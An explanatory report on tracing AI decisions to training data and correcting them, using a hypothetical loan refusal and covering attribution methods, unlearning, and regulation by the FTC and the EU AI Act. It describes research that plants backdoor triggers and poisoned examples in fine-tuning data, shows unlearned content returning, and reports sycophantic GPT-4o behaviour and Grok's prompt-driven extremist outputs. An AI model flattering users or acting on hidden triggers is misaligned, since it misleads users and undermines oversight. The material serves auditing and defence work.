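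TracIn estimates an example's influence from the training steps themselves. If η is the size of a training step, one step on example z changes the test loss by about −η × ∇L(test) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up η × ∇L(test) · ∇L(z) over copies of the model saved during training. In the ten-loan example, at a predicted default rate of 0.40, the product of the gradients is 0.40 × (−0.60) = −0.24. It is negative because training on the false default made the prediction worse for the borrower who repaid. TracIn needs no Hessian, but as a result it ignores how much the other loans would have limited the change in the parameters. It also needs the saved copies, which a provider may have deleted.

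OLMoTrace instead searches trillions of words of training text for the longest word-for-word matches with an output. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and the search finds training documents with the same phrases about her birth date and Eurovision win. An auditor can read those documents, so a match is much easier to verify than a gradient score. But a match only shows that the words were in the data. The model might have written the same sentence without that document, especially if a thousand others contain the phrase. The method also can't be applied to the lender's scoring model, because that model outputs a number and not text.

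### Scoring the estimates against retrained models

Researchers usually test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score. They draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and retrain the model on each subset. They then add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and rank the subsets by these totals. The linear datamodeling score measures how closely this ranking matches the ranking by the retrained models' outputs, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

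In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained GPT-2 small on 400 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset, with 20 seeds for each half. The attribution method EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, scored 0.464 against five retrainings per half. This is clearly better than guessing, but a ranking this rough would misplace many groups of documents.

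Random variation between training runs can lower the score of even a perfect method. If the variance from random seeds is λ times the variance from changing the data, and the researchers average R retrainings per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For a small image classifier, Vary and colleagues found a λ of 3.43, so with five retrainings a perfect method would score only about 0.77. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, and correcting for it would raise EK-FAC's score only to roughly 0.48, so noise explains little of EK-FAC's shortfall. Their main contribution is a set of corrections that reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings, which could make such tests practical for more auditors.

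The score is weak evidence about any one example, since it tests sums over large subsets. *RL-IF* (2026) adopted it partly because, in its experiments, removing a single training record often had an effect too small to distinguish from noise. Sums also miss interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes subsets with the same total score, of which four produce a good result and two a bad one. A lender could run into this problem if its data contains two copies of the same loan. Removing either copy may barely change the model's score, while removing both does change it.

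### Why similar text may not be the influential text

Similarity to an output can be a poor guide to which training examples caused it. Koh and Liang compared influence with plain similarity in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the influence formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a new 7. When they included it, many of the 7s were harmful. In the model's terms, those images were very different from the new one, and training on them made the model less confident that the new one was a 7.

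Training text can influence a language model's output even when the two are about different topics. Barez and colleagues show a model translating a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influence function picked out a training text about a singer's career, presumably because it alternated between English sentences and Chinese translations.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this more systematically. They trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any of the sentences they could find that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about two named things. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences must have mattered for those. They then counted how many of each attribution method's ten top-ranked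 sentences had the property.

The results varied greatly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples had the right construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search found them every time. For facts, the best result was 35% in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia.

Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences chosen with K-FAC mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. About 22% of the sentences were verbless fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the researchers had rescaled the scores in a way that favours very short texts.

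Influence can also be spread across too many examples for a short list to capture. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting the facts a Wikipedia model had learned, its accuracy on facts with enough coverage fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model evidently picked up most of those facts, or good guesses at them, from other sentences. The filters may have missed some mentions, the models were small, and the researchers trained each with only one seed. Even so, the result suggests that an output may not trace back to any single document. If the lender's summarising model keeps leaving out dates of birth, the cause may be 10,000 old case notes that each left one out, and deleting the ten most influential would not fix the problem.

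### Finding planted examples after fine-tuning

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with representation gradient tracing (RepT), which compares the model's internal activity instead of its parameters. For each training example, RepT takes two lists of numbers from one layer of the network. The first is the internal state at the last word of the prompt. The second is the gradient at the first word of the response, which describes how the internal state would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the two lists and measures how similar they are to the same lists for the bad output.

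The researchers planted bad examples in three language models' fine-tuning data so that they would know in advance which examples an attribution method should identify. One experiment mixed 250 harmful answers into 4,750 ordinary examples. Another altered 5% of 5,000 examples so that the prefix "TY" would trigger a changed response, called a backdoor. Two more planted 100 factual errors among 900 ordinary examples, one giving the chemical symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag and the other replacing Canada with Korea. After training, the models showed the planted behaviour in 78% to 100% of tests.

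The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows:

| Planted examples | Examples checked | RepT | Best of six other methods | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Top 100 | 100% | 45% | 5% |
| Backdoor | Top 100 | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Silver error | Top 50 | 99.7% | 65% | 10% |
| Canada error | Top 50 | 91.5% | 54% | 10% |

RepT was also fast, taking about five hours on a model with 70 billion parameters. Planted harmful examples made up 98.5% of its top 100 results, compared with 38% for the best rival, which took nearly as long. RepT can also identify single words in the training data. When a model wrongly gave Na as the element with atomic number 47, RepT highlighted "Na" in a training sentence about Roman coins.

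These figures are impressive for a search tool, but they don't measure leave-one-out influence. With 250 harmful examples in the data, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, yet RepT ranks them all near the top. The planted examples were also distinctive, so a simple search for "TY" or "Na" might have done as well as RepT on some of the tests. The comparison didn't include such a search, because all six rival methods relied on gradients.

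The lender's wrong labels would be harder to find this way. The 150 borrowers who repaid have the same recorded features and the same "defaulted" label as the 250 who didn't. Any method that looks for examples resembling the refused applicant's file would return borrowers from both groups, and only the repayment records would show which labels were wrong.

### Behaviour learned through reinforcement learning

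In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers, called rollouts, to a prompt. A program gives each rollout a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model generates its own examples as it learns, so there is no fixed dataset to search.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tests of whether attribution methods can find the rollouts that taught a model a behaviour. The planted behaviour was replying "QZXBT" to prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz". Ten ordinary training examples first taught the model the link. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for including QZXBT. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the bonus rollouts had cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three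 runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect, so the bonus rollouts did contribute to the behaviour, and a good attribution method should identify them.

The first results looked promising. The table gives the share of the selected rollouts that had in fact received the bonus:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the behaviour | 40% | 38% | 42% |
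| TRAK-style | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |

All the methods did more than four times as well as chance, including the third, which ignores the behaviour and picks the steps with the largest gradients. In this type of training, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers to it get the same reward. The planted bonus made rewards unequal, which produced large gradients, so the methods had found the steps where the model was learning anything at all. Among the early steps where training did change the model, every method did about as well as picking at random. This was partly unavoidable, because the software had stored one gradient per step rather than one per rollout.

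Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. By that stage the model had learned the trick so well that it rarely replied without QZXBT. Ranking replies by the probability the model assigned them identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method. After a correction for this, the main gradient method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. When Nautiyal generated fresh replies from the second run's model and repeated the test, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone who ran the test only once could have concluded either that the method works or that it doesn't, depending on luck.

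In all three runs, the gradient of the trigger word alone, rather than of the whole reply, pointed in the direction of the behaviour, as long as the comparison used the word as it appeared in real replies. Scoring single words may therefore be more promising than scoring whole rollouts.

An early version of the software kept only the first 65,536 of the model's parameters, which did not include the ones for the trigger word, so its results were worthless however reasonable they looked. The training logs held only hashes of the rollouts, and the text that had taught the model was gone, so Nautiyal had to generate new replies to study. A provider that wants to trace such behaviour later has to keep the text of the rollouts.

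Nautiyal tested only one small model with one artificial behaviour, and did not test RepT. The task was also harder than Li and colleagues', since the rollouts with and without the bonus came from the same model and could be nearly identical. Still, a firm that offers a regulator an attribution result for a model trained in this way should at least have to show that it outperforms gradient size and fluency, and that it is reproduced in a second run.

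### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge attribution by whether it helps them choose better training data. A list of influential documents applies only to the model it came from, but developers could test a general property of those documents on new data and, if it held up, turn it into a rule for choosing what to train on. The paper reports no new experiments, but says its position would be refuted if rules derived from attribution failed to beat low-compute filters when both approaches used the same total compute, including the compute used for attribution.

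Matlin and colleagues also distinguish claims that are easily confused. A high attribution score doesn't establish that the example will matter in the next training run, since the model may have nothing more to learn from it. A pattern that people recognise among the top examples may not be what the model depends on. A change to the data can also improve the model even if the reason for making it was wrong. Suppose the provider notices that many of the highest-scoring loans come from one branch, blames that branch's labels, drops the loans and gets better predictions. The labels may have been correct, and the branch's customers may just have been unlike everyone else's.

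Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a small model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Much of the problem was that common words and isolated odd words had inflated the scores of harmless documents. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed short toxic passages during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Attribution was more useful than the first attempt suggested, but only at the level of words rather than whole documents.

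In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) describe a corrective action that worked even though the explanation behind it was weak. They traced how 200 fine-tuning examples affected a language model's refusals of harmful requests, using a simple formula as a stand-in for the model. The formula predicted refusals correctly in 64% to 70% of cases, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct in 50% to 68%. Yet retraining without the examples that mainly affected the wrong features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all the examples.

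A regulator, unlike a developer, asks about a refusal that has already happened. An attribution method could do worse than a filter that needs little compute at choosing new data and still help the lender find the loans that influenced the score of 560. But high influence isn't a sign of error. In a medical text dataset labelled by automatic rules, Koh and colleagues found that a rule's influence rose with the number of examples it labelled and had no clear relationship to its accuracy.

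A regulator has to decide which records to check by hand, and it can test whether attribution scores help. The provider could look up the repayment history of the 200 "defaulted" loans with the highest scores and of 200 other "defaulted" loans picked at random. If the provider found 70 wrong labels in the first set and 20 in the second, the scores would have saved a lot of work, even if they were poor estimates of what retraining would show. If it found about 20 in each, the regulator could ignore the scores and ask for a larger random sample.

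## Corrective action once a cause is found

Corrective action is any step that repairs a wrong decision, its cause or the harm it did. The main argument for tracing a decision back to its cause is that the firm can then repair it. That argument needs four premises:

1. The firm can reproduce the output.
2. The trace leads to a cause of the output, and not to something that merely accompanies it.
3. Changing the cause changes the output.
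4. The repair reaches everyone with the same problem and doesn't create new errors.

An auditor could test the first three in an afternoon for the false entry on the refused applicant's file, but any of the four can fail for a behaviour that a language model learned in training.

### Reproducing the output and isolating its cause

A replay of the refused application returns 560 every time. A language model's answers vary, so the firm has to reproduce the rate at which the problem occurs. For *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri asked the language model OLMo 2 7B to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, and it refused in all 100 attempts. When they added "no more than 50 words", it complied in 95 of 100. Somebody who tried the longer request only once and got a refusal could have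 wrongly dismissed a complaint about it. The 95% rate is also the baseline for judging a repair.

To check whether the traced examples caused a behavior or were only correlated with it, a firm can retrain the model once without them and once without the same number of random examples, then compare the results. Nautiyal ran a test of this kind and confirmed that the rewarded rollouts helped cause the planted "QZXBT" reply. Removing them did not eliminate the reply, however. In one run, the model still gave it to about 65% of the test prompts because of its earlier training.

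A single retraining can also mislead. Nautiyal's three main runs had identical settings, but the final models showed the behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. If a firm deleted some data, retrained once and saw the rate fall from 100% to 40%, the deletion might not have caused the fall.

### Where the fault lies

The right repair depends on where in the system the fault is. The fault may be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm gives a language model before each user's message.

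| Place | Example of a fault | Repair | What the repair can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | A stranger's missed payments on a file | Correct the entry and the program that added it | Earlier decisions that used the same error |
| Threshold or rule | A cut-off of 600 where the lender had approved 580 | Change the number | Refusals of people who scored 580 to 599 |
| System prompt | An instruction to leave personal details out of summaries | Edit the instruction | Summaries that officers have already relied on |
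| Training data or labels | Repaid loans marked as defaults | Correct the data and retrain | Refusals by the old model |
| Training objective | A reward for answers that users like, whether or not they are true | Change the objective and retrain | Copies of the old model in other products |

A lender can change an entry, a threshold or a prompt within hours and test the result on stored cases. Changing the training data or the objective requires training a new model, which may score every applicant differently.

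Because of this, a lender may repair the wrong part. If the lender here had lowered its threshold to 560, it would have approved the refused applicant, but also everyone else, because 560 is the lowest score its simple model gives. The false entry would still have been on the file.

### Repairing the file

The lender removes the stranger's missed payments and runs model 7.2 on the corrected file. The score is 630, and the lender approves the loan. Nothing else changed between the two runs, so the missed payments caused the different result.

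The correction also has to reach the credit agency. If the lender edits only its own copy, the false entry will return with the agency's next reply, and other lenders will keep seeing it. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The lender's forward trace found 900 files with somebody else's missed payments, and the lender had refused 240 of those applicants. It can replay those 240 decisions without the false entries. Perhaps 210 applicants now score 630, and 30 still score 560 because they have missed payments of their own. The lender should offer the 210 a new decision based on their present circumstances, since the matching program ran for four years and their incomes and debts may have changed. Correcting the scores doesn't compensate applicants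 who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate for the extra interest.

A search limited to refusals would miss the other 660 people, who were not refused. A false entry on its own lowers a score from 660 to 620, so a lender that sets interest rates by score may have charged them too much.

Changing the matching program to prevent false matches can make it miss true ones. Version 2.4 compared surnames and postcodes. A version that also requires the same date of birth would reject the false matches, but also some true ones where a bank had mistyped the date. Those borrowers' missed payments would disappear from their files, and lenders would underestimate the risk of lending to them. The agency can estimate how often this happens by running both versions on the same reports and checking by hand a sample of the matches that only the old version made.

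### Repairing the labels

Correcting the labels matters to people whose files correctly show both a high debt ratio and missed payments. It doesn't help the applicant who was first refused, who never missed a payment and now has the loan.

Before changing anything, the provider has to decide what a correct label is. If it defines a bad loan as one that fell 90 days behind, the 150 borrowers who eventually repaid may well fit that definition. In that case, the fault is in the definition rather than the records, and the provider must apply a new definition to all 80,000 loans. If it relabelled only the 500 borrowers with both entries, a late payer who repaid would count as good in that group and bad everywhere else.

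With the 150 labels corrected, the default rate among the 500 falls from 80% to 50%. A new model, version 7.3, would give such files a higher score, perhaps 585. But if a regulator ordered only this correction, most of these refusals would probably stand, because few lenders would accept a 50% risk of default.

The provider then has to revalidate the model, and the test data probably contain the same wrong labels. Suppose the test set includes 50 borrowers with both entries. The old labels mark 40 of them as defaulters, 15 wrongly. A model that predicts default for all 50 is right 40 times by the old labels and only 25 times by the corrected ones. If the provider corrects the training labels but not the test labels, the retrained model will score worse than the old one despite being better, and the validators may reject it.

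A real scoring model uses many more than two features, so new labels will move some applicants across the threshold in both directions. The lender can run versions 7.2 and 7.3 on its last 10,000 applications. If 300 refusals become approvals and 40 approvals become refusals, it needs to know whether the 40 are new errors or ordinary variation between training runs, and retraining on the old labels with a different random seed would help to show which. If that retraining also turns about 40 approvals into refusals, the new labels are probably not responsible. The lender should also check the threshold, because a score of 600 may mean a different level of risk in the new model.

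The lender should reopen the 300 former refusals. It can't check those decisions against outcomes, because nobody knows whether a person who never got a loan would have repaid it. It can only tell the applicants that the corrected model would have treated them differently, and invite them to apply again.

### Rollback and sharded retraining

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. It is fast, and it works even if nobody knows the cause of the fault, provided that the firm kept the earlier version and that version doesn't have the same fault. The lender could use a rollback to undo a faulty change to its data-preparation code, but going back from model 7.2 to 7.1 wouldn't fix the problem with the labels if the provider had trained both models on the same loans.

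Retraining is the most dependable way to remove the effect of bad data, but it takes a lot of computation for large models. Sharded training, known as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), reduces the computation needed for later deletions. The provider might divide its 80,000 loans into 20 shards of 4,000, train a separate model on each, and use the average of the 20 scores. To delete one borrower's record, it retrains only the model whose shard contained that record, which leaves no part of the system trained on it. Within each shard, the provider adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the record was added.

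SISA is much better suited to handling a single deletion request than to fixing the faulty labels. If the 150 wrong labels are scattered at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%, so the provider would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Each shard would also contain only about 25 of the 500 borrowers with both entries, which is too few to estimate their risk well.

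### Unlearning, and what comes back

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. SISA achieves this exactly, while most methods for language models approximate it by adjusting the finished model. In gradient ascent, the simplest of these approximate methods, the developer changes the parameters to increase the model's error on the unwanted examples. The standard for success is a model retrained without those examples, but firms use approximate methods to avoid that retraining.

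The unwanted content often returns when the developer trains the model further. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions and answers. The first set named the same ten authors and covered facts such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same sentence form as the deleted questions. In one comparison, where the unlearning method was gradient ascent, the model still did not give the ten authors' full names when asked, even after long training on the first set, but a few training steps on the second set restored them.

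Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that training on sentences with the same structure pushes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the deleted answers would. They found that paraphrasing the unwanted questions in many forms before unlearning made the names much less likely to return. If a lender's summarising model had unlearned one customer's case notes, the next monthly update on new notes written to the same template could bring the deleted notes back.

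An answer that returns after unlearning might also be something that any model would learn or guess from the new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) controls for this in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. It compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the deleted facts but received the same further training. Only recovery beyond the second model's performance shows that the unlearning was incomplete.

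Compression can undo unlearning without any new training. Firms often compress a model by storing its parameters with less precision, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.5 either way. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that at 4 bits per parameter, more than 99.9% of parameters rounded to the same value before and after standard unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports a much smaller rebound, of 0.06 to 0.07 on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, but it occurred with every gradient-based method tested.

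An auditor has to test the compressed version of the model that the firm runs, and test it again after each update. There is no good reason to use approximate unlearning for a credit model that takes a minute to retrain.

### Removing traced data and retraining

Xiao and Aranguri then traced and removed the cause of the behaviour they had found in OLMo 2. The behaviour appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted one. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying with the harmful requests and refusing them. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched that pattern.

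| Change before retraining | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 models that had written the data | 84% |

In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer usually complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused, so many of the pairs looked mislabelled. This explains why swapping the two answers worked better than removing the pairs. Correcting the 150 loan labels likewise lowers the predicted default rate more than deleting those loans does.

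Removing or swapping pairs had small side effects. Both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping also slightly lowered its score on a mathematics test. Removing four source models was a blunter repair, which would have discarded about 37% of the data if the 20 models had contributed equally. Different ranking methods also picked different sets of four, so the result doesn't establish that those particular models caused the problem.

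The same method failed on another behaviour. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs did not lower it. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in in any of them.

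The cause lay in which models had written the answers, rather than in any particular pair. In half of the data, a large model had written all the accepted answers and a small one all the rejected answers, and the large model was sycophantic 22.5 times as often. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the rate of sycophancy was 35%. When they reversed the accepted and rejected answers, it was 0.6%. Reversal isn't a practical repair, because it trains the model to produce worse answers. They suggest choosing models with similar rates of sycophancy to write both sides. Someone could have found that repair from a lineage record of which model wrote which answers, but not from a list of the most influential pairs.

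A broader test gave mostly negative results. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits that a version of OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning, such as using bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training examples with several attribution methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusing harmful requests was the one clear exception. Even after they deleted all bold formatting from the training data, the model used bold type in as many answers as before.

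They suspect the model had acquired most of these habits in earlier training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Training only on coding problems produced many of the same habits, which supports this explanation. The experiment used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, so full-scale training might behave differently.

Rosser and Lee also checked their methods on a planted fault. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then removed 6,000 examples in different ways:

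| How the researchers chose the 6,000 examples | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% |
| At random | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence estimates | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activity | 6.14% |
| Probe trained to recognise the behaviour | 2.65% |
| A language model that read every example | 0% |
| The record of which dataset each example came from | 0% |

The influence estimates took the most computation but did little better than chance, while the source record worked perfectly with almost none. But someone has to suspect the right source before checking its record, and in this test the researchers already knew which one it was because they had put the fault there themselves.

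Selecting good data may be easier than finding and removing all the bad data. *Concept Influence* describes training a model on only the "safest" 5% of a chat dataset. The model became as capable as one trained on the whole dataset and behaved less harmfully.

### How OpenAI and xAI found their faults

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

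OpenAI published its explanation on the Friday after the rollback. It believed that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. The diagnosis is plausible, but it came from knowing what had changed in the update, and the account mentions no method for explaining individual outputs. It also does not mention retraining the model without the new reward, which would test whether that reward was a cause or only a correlate.

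OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing the cause, but this also removed any improvements the update had made. Preventing a repeat was harder. Some expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements and the feedback from trial users were positive. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI later added one and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

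Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also failed because of changes to its instructions. In May 2025 it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May failure, xAI said it would publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

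In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back old instructions, which were active for 16 hours. xAI said its engineers then experimented with removing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. This is the same kind of test as deleting the missed payments and rerunning the score, and it gives xAI's account of the cause better support than OpenAI's. xAI also thanked users for feedback that identified the abuse, in a statement reported in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

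The May repair did not prevent the July failure because it controlled edits to the prompt, and the July instructions arrived through a code update. xAI stated that the July cause was independent of the underlying language model. That is right about what had changed, but even after the company removed the old code, the model would still write such posts if instructed to.

### Orders to delete models

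In several cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. According to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The reasoning is that a company shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed using that data.

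Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition for business clients. The FTC alleged that the company combined users' faces with other images to make four datasets, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The 2021 settlement, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information and confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. Mintz reports that the company did so in January 2022.

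Because of the phrase "in whole or in part", the FTC had to show only that the company had used a given photo in development, not that the photo had influenced any prediction. A company with good lineage records can tell which models used the photos, but one with poor records may not know which models to delete. The FTC also depends on the company's honesty in its sworn statement, since outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept a hidden copy of a model.

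The 2022 case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. Based on user records, the FTC alleged that hundreds of people who had signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had alleged that Kurbo trained an algorithm on the data, so WW may have had no algorithms to destroy.

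The case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is the closest to the refused loan. From 2012 to 2020 it used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system made thousands of false matches. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC based its 2023 complaint on patterns in the matches, such as the same person being flagged at dozens of stores across the country, and on the company's failures, such as not testing the system's accuracy or keeping out low-quality images. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid must also investigate complaints about any later biometric system and answer them in writing.

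In its accounts of these three cases, the FTC does not mention any method for explaining predictions. Investigators relied on evidence of where the data came from, what the companies had told people, and how often the systems went wrong.

Deletion punishes a company and stops it from using the model, but it may do little for the people affected. If a regulator ordered the lender's provider to delete model 7.2, the stranger's missed payments would stay on the refused applicant's file, and a new model trained on the same labels would repeat the fault. The FTC now seems less keen on deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy must "actually solve the problem". A settlement with the dating company OkCupid on the same day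 required no deletion.

### Duties to correct and report under the AI Act

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act covers faults in high-risk systems after their release, and will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct it, withdraw it from the market, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and notify the market surveillance authority.

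Article 20 applies only if the system breaches the Act, so a wrong decision alone doesn't trigger it. In the case of the refused loan, the scoring system may have complied fully but received false data from the credit agency. The wrong labels are more likely to be a breach, because Article 10 requires training data to be free of errors as far as possible.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete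 report first, so it can't wait until it has finished tracing the cause. One refusal due to a false entry would probably not count as a serious incident, but evidence that a scoring system had unlawfully discriminated against hundreds of applicants might.

Under Article 79, if the authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline it sets, at most 15 working days away. That is long enough for a rollback, but perhaps not for relabelling 80,000 loans, retraining the model and revalidating it. A provider that can't finish in time may have to take the system out of use until it does.

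The operator must take corrective action for every affected system it has made available in the EU. Other lenders that use the same model therefore get the repair too, but it doesn't change their past decisions. None of the three articles expressly requires a lender to reopen old refusals, so applicants who were refused have to rely on data protection and credit law, or on the lender's goodwill.

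Correcting a model quickly can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The provider should keep dataset version 12 and model 7.2 unchanged when it trains version 7.3. If it overwrites them, nobody will be able to replay the old refusals or check whether the labels caused them.

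## What auditors need and which evidence supplies it

Even a faithful explanation of the refused loan could not show that the missed payments belonged to a stranger. This gives some reason to doubt the usual argument for explainable AI, which is that an auditor can check a firm's decisions if the firm can explain its predictions. The argument assumes that auditors mainly ask about single predictions, that an explanation is good enough evidence to answer their questions, and that they have the access and skills to use it.

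An auditor who investigates the lender may have several quite different questions:

| Question | Evidence needed | How to get it | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the data right? | The source of each entry, with the name and date of birth attached to it | Decision record; data lineage | The credit agency's matching records |
| Did the model use a forbidden factor, or a stand-in for one? | The model's output when only that factor changes | Scoring the same files twice with one value altered | Permission to run the model |
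| Does the system treat a group worse? | Decisions and later outcomes for everyone, by group | Comparing approval and error rates | Group membership; outcomes for people the firm refused |
| Did the model change after approval? | The approved version and the version in use | Hashes, version logs and replay | Old versions of a vendor's model |
| Why did the model learn this? | Training data, labels and settings | Lineage and attribution to find suspects, then retraining | Reliable labels; the computing power to retrain |

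Explaining a single prediction helps most with the question about data, because the auditor can use the explanation to decide which of several hundred inputs to check first. It can also help the auditor look for a forbidden factor. If the explanations for many refusals give the postcode a large share of the weight, the auditor knows to alter the postcode when running the model.

Explanations of single decisions, however faithful, are almost useless for answering the question about groups. Suppose the lender refuses 300 of 1,000 men and 440 of 1,000 women, and all 740 letters truthfully cite debt or missed payments. An auditor could read every letter without learning the approval rates, because approved applicants didn't get letters.

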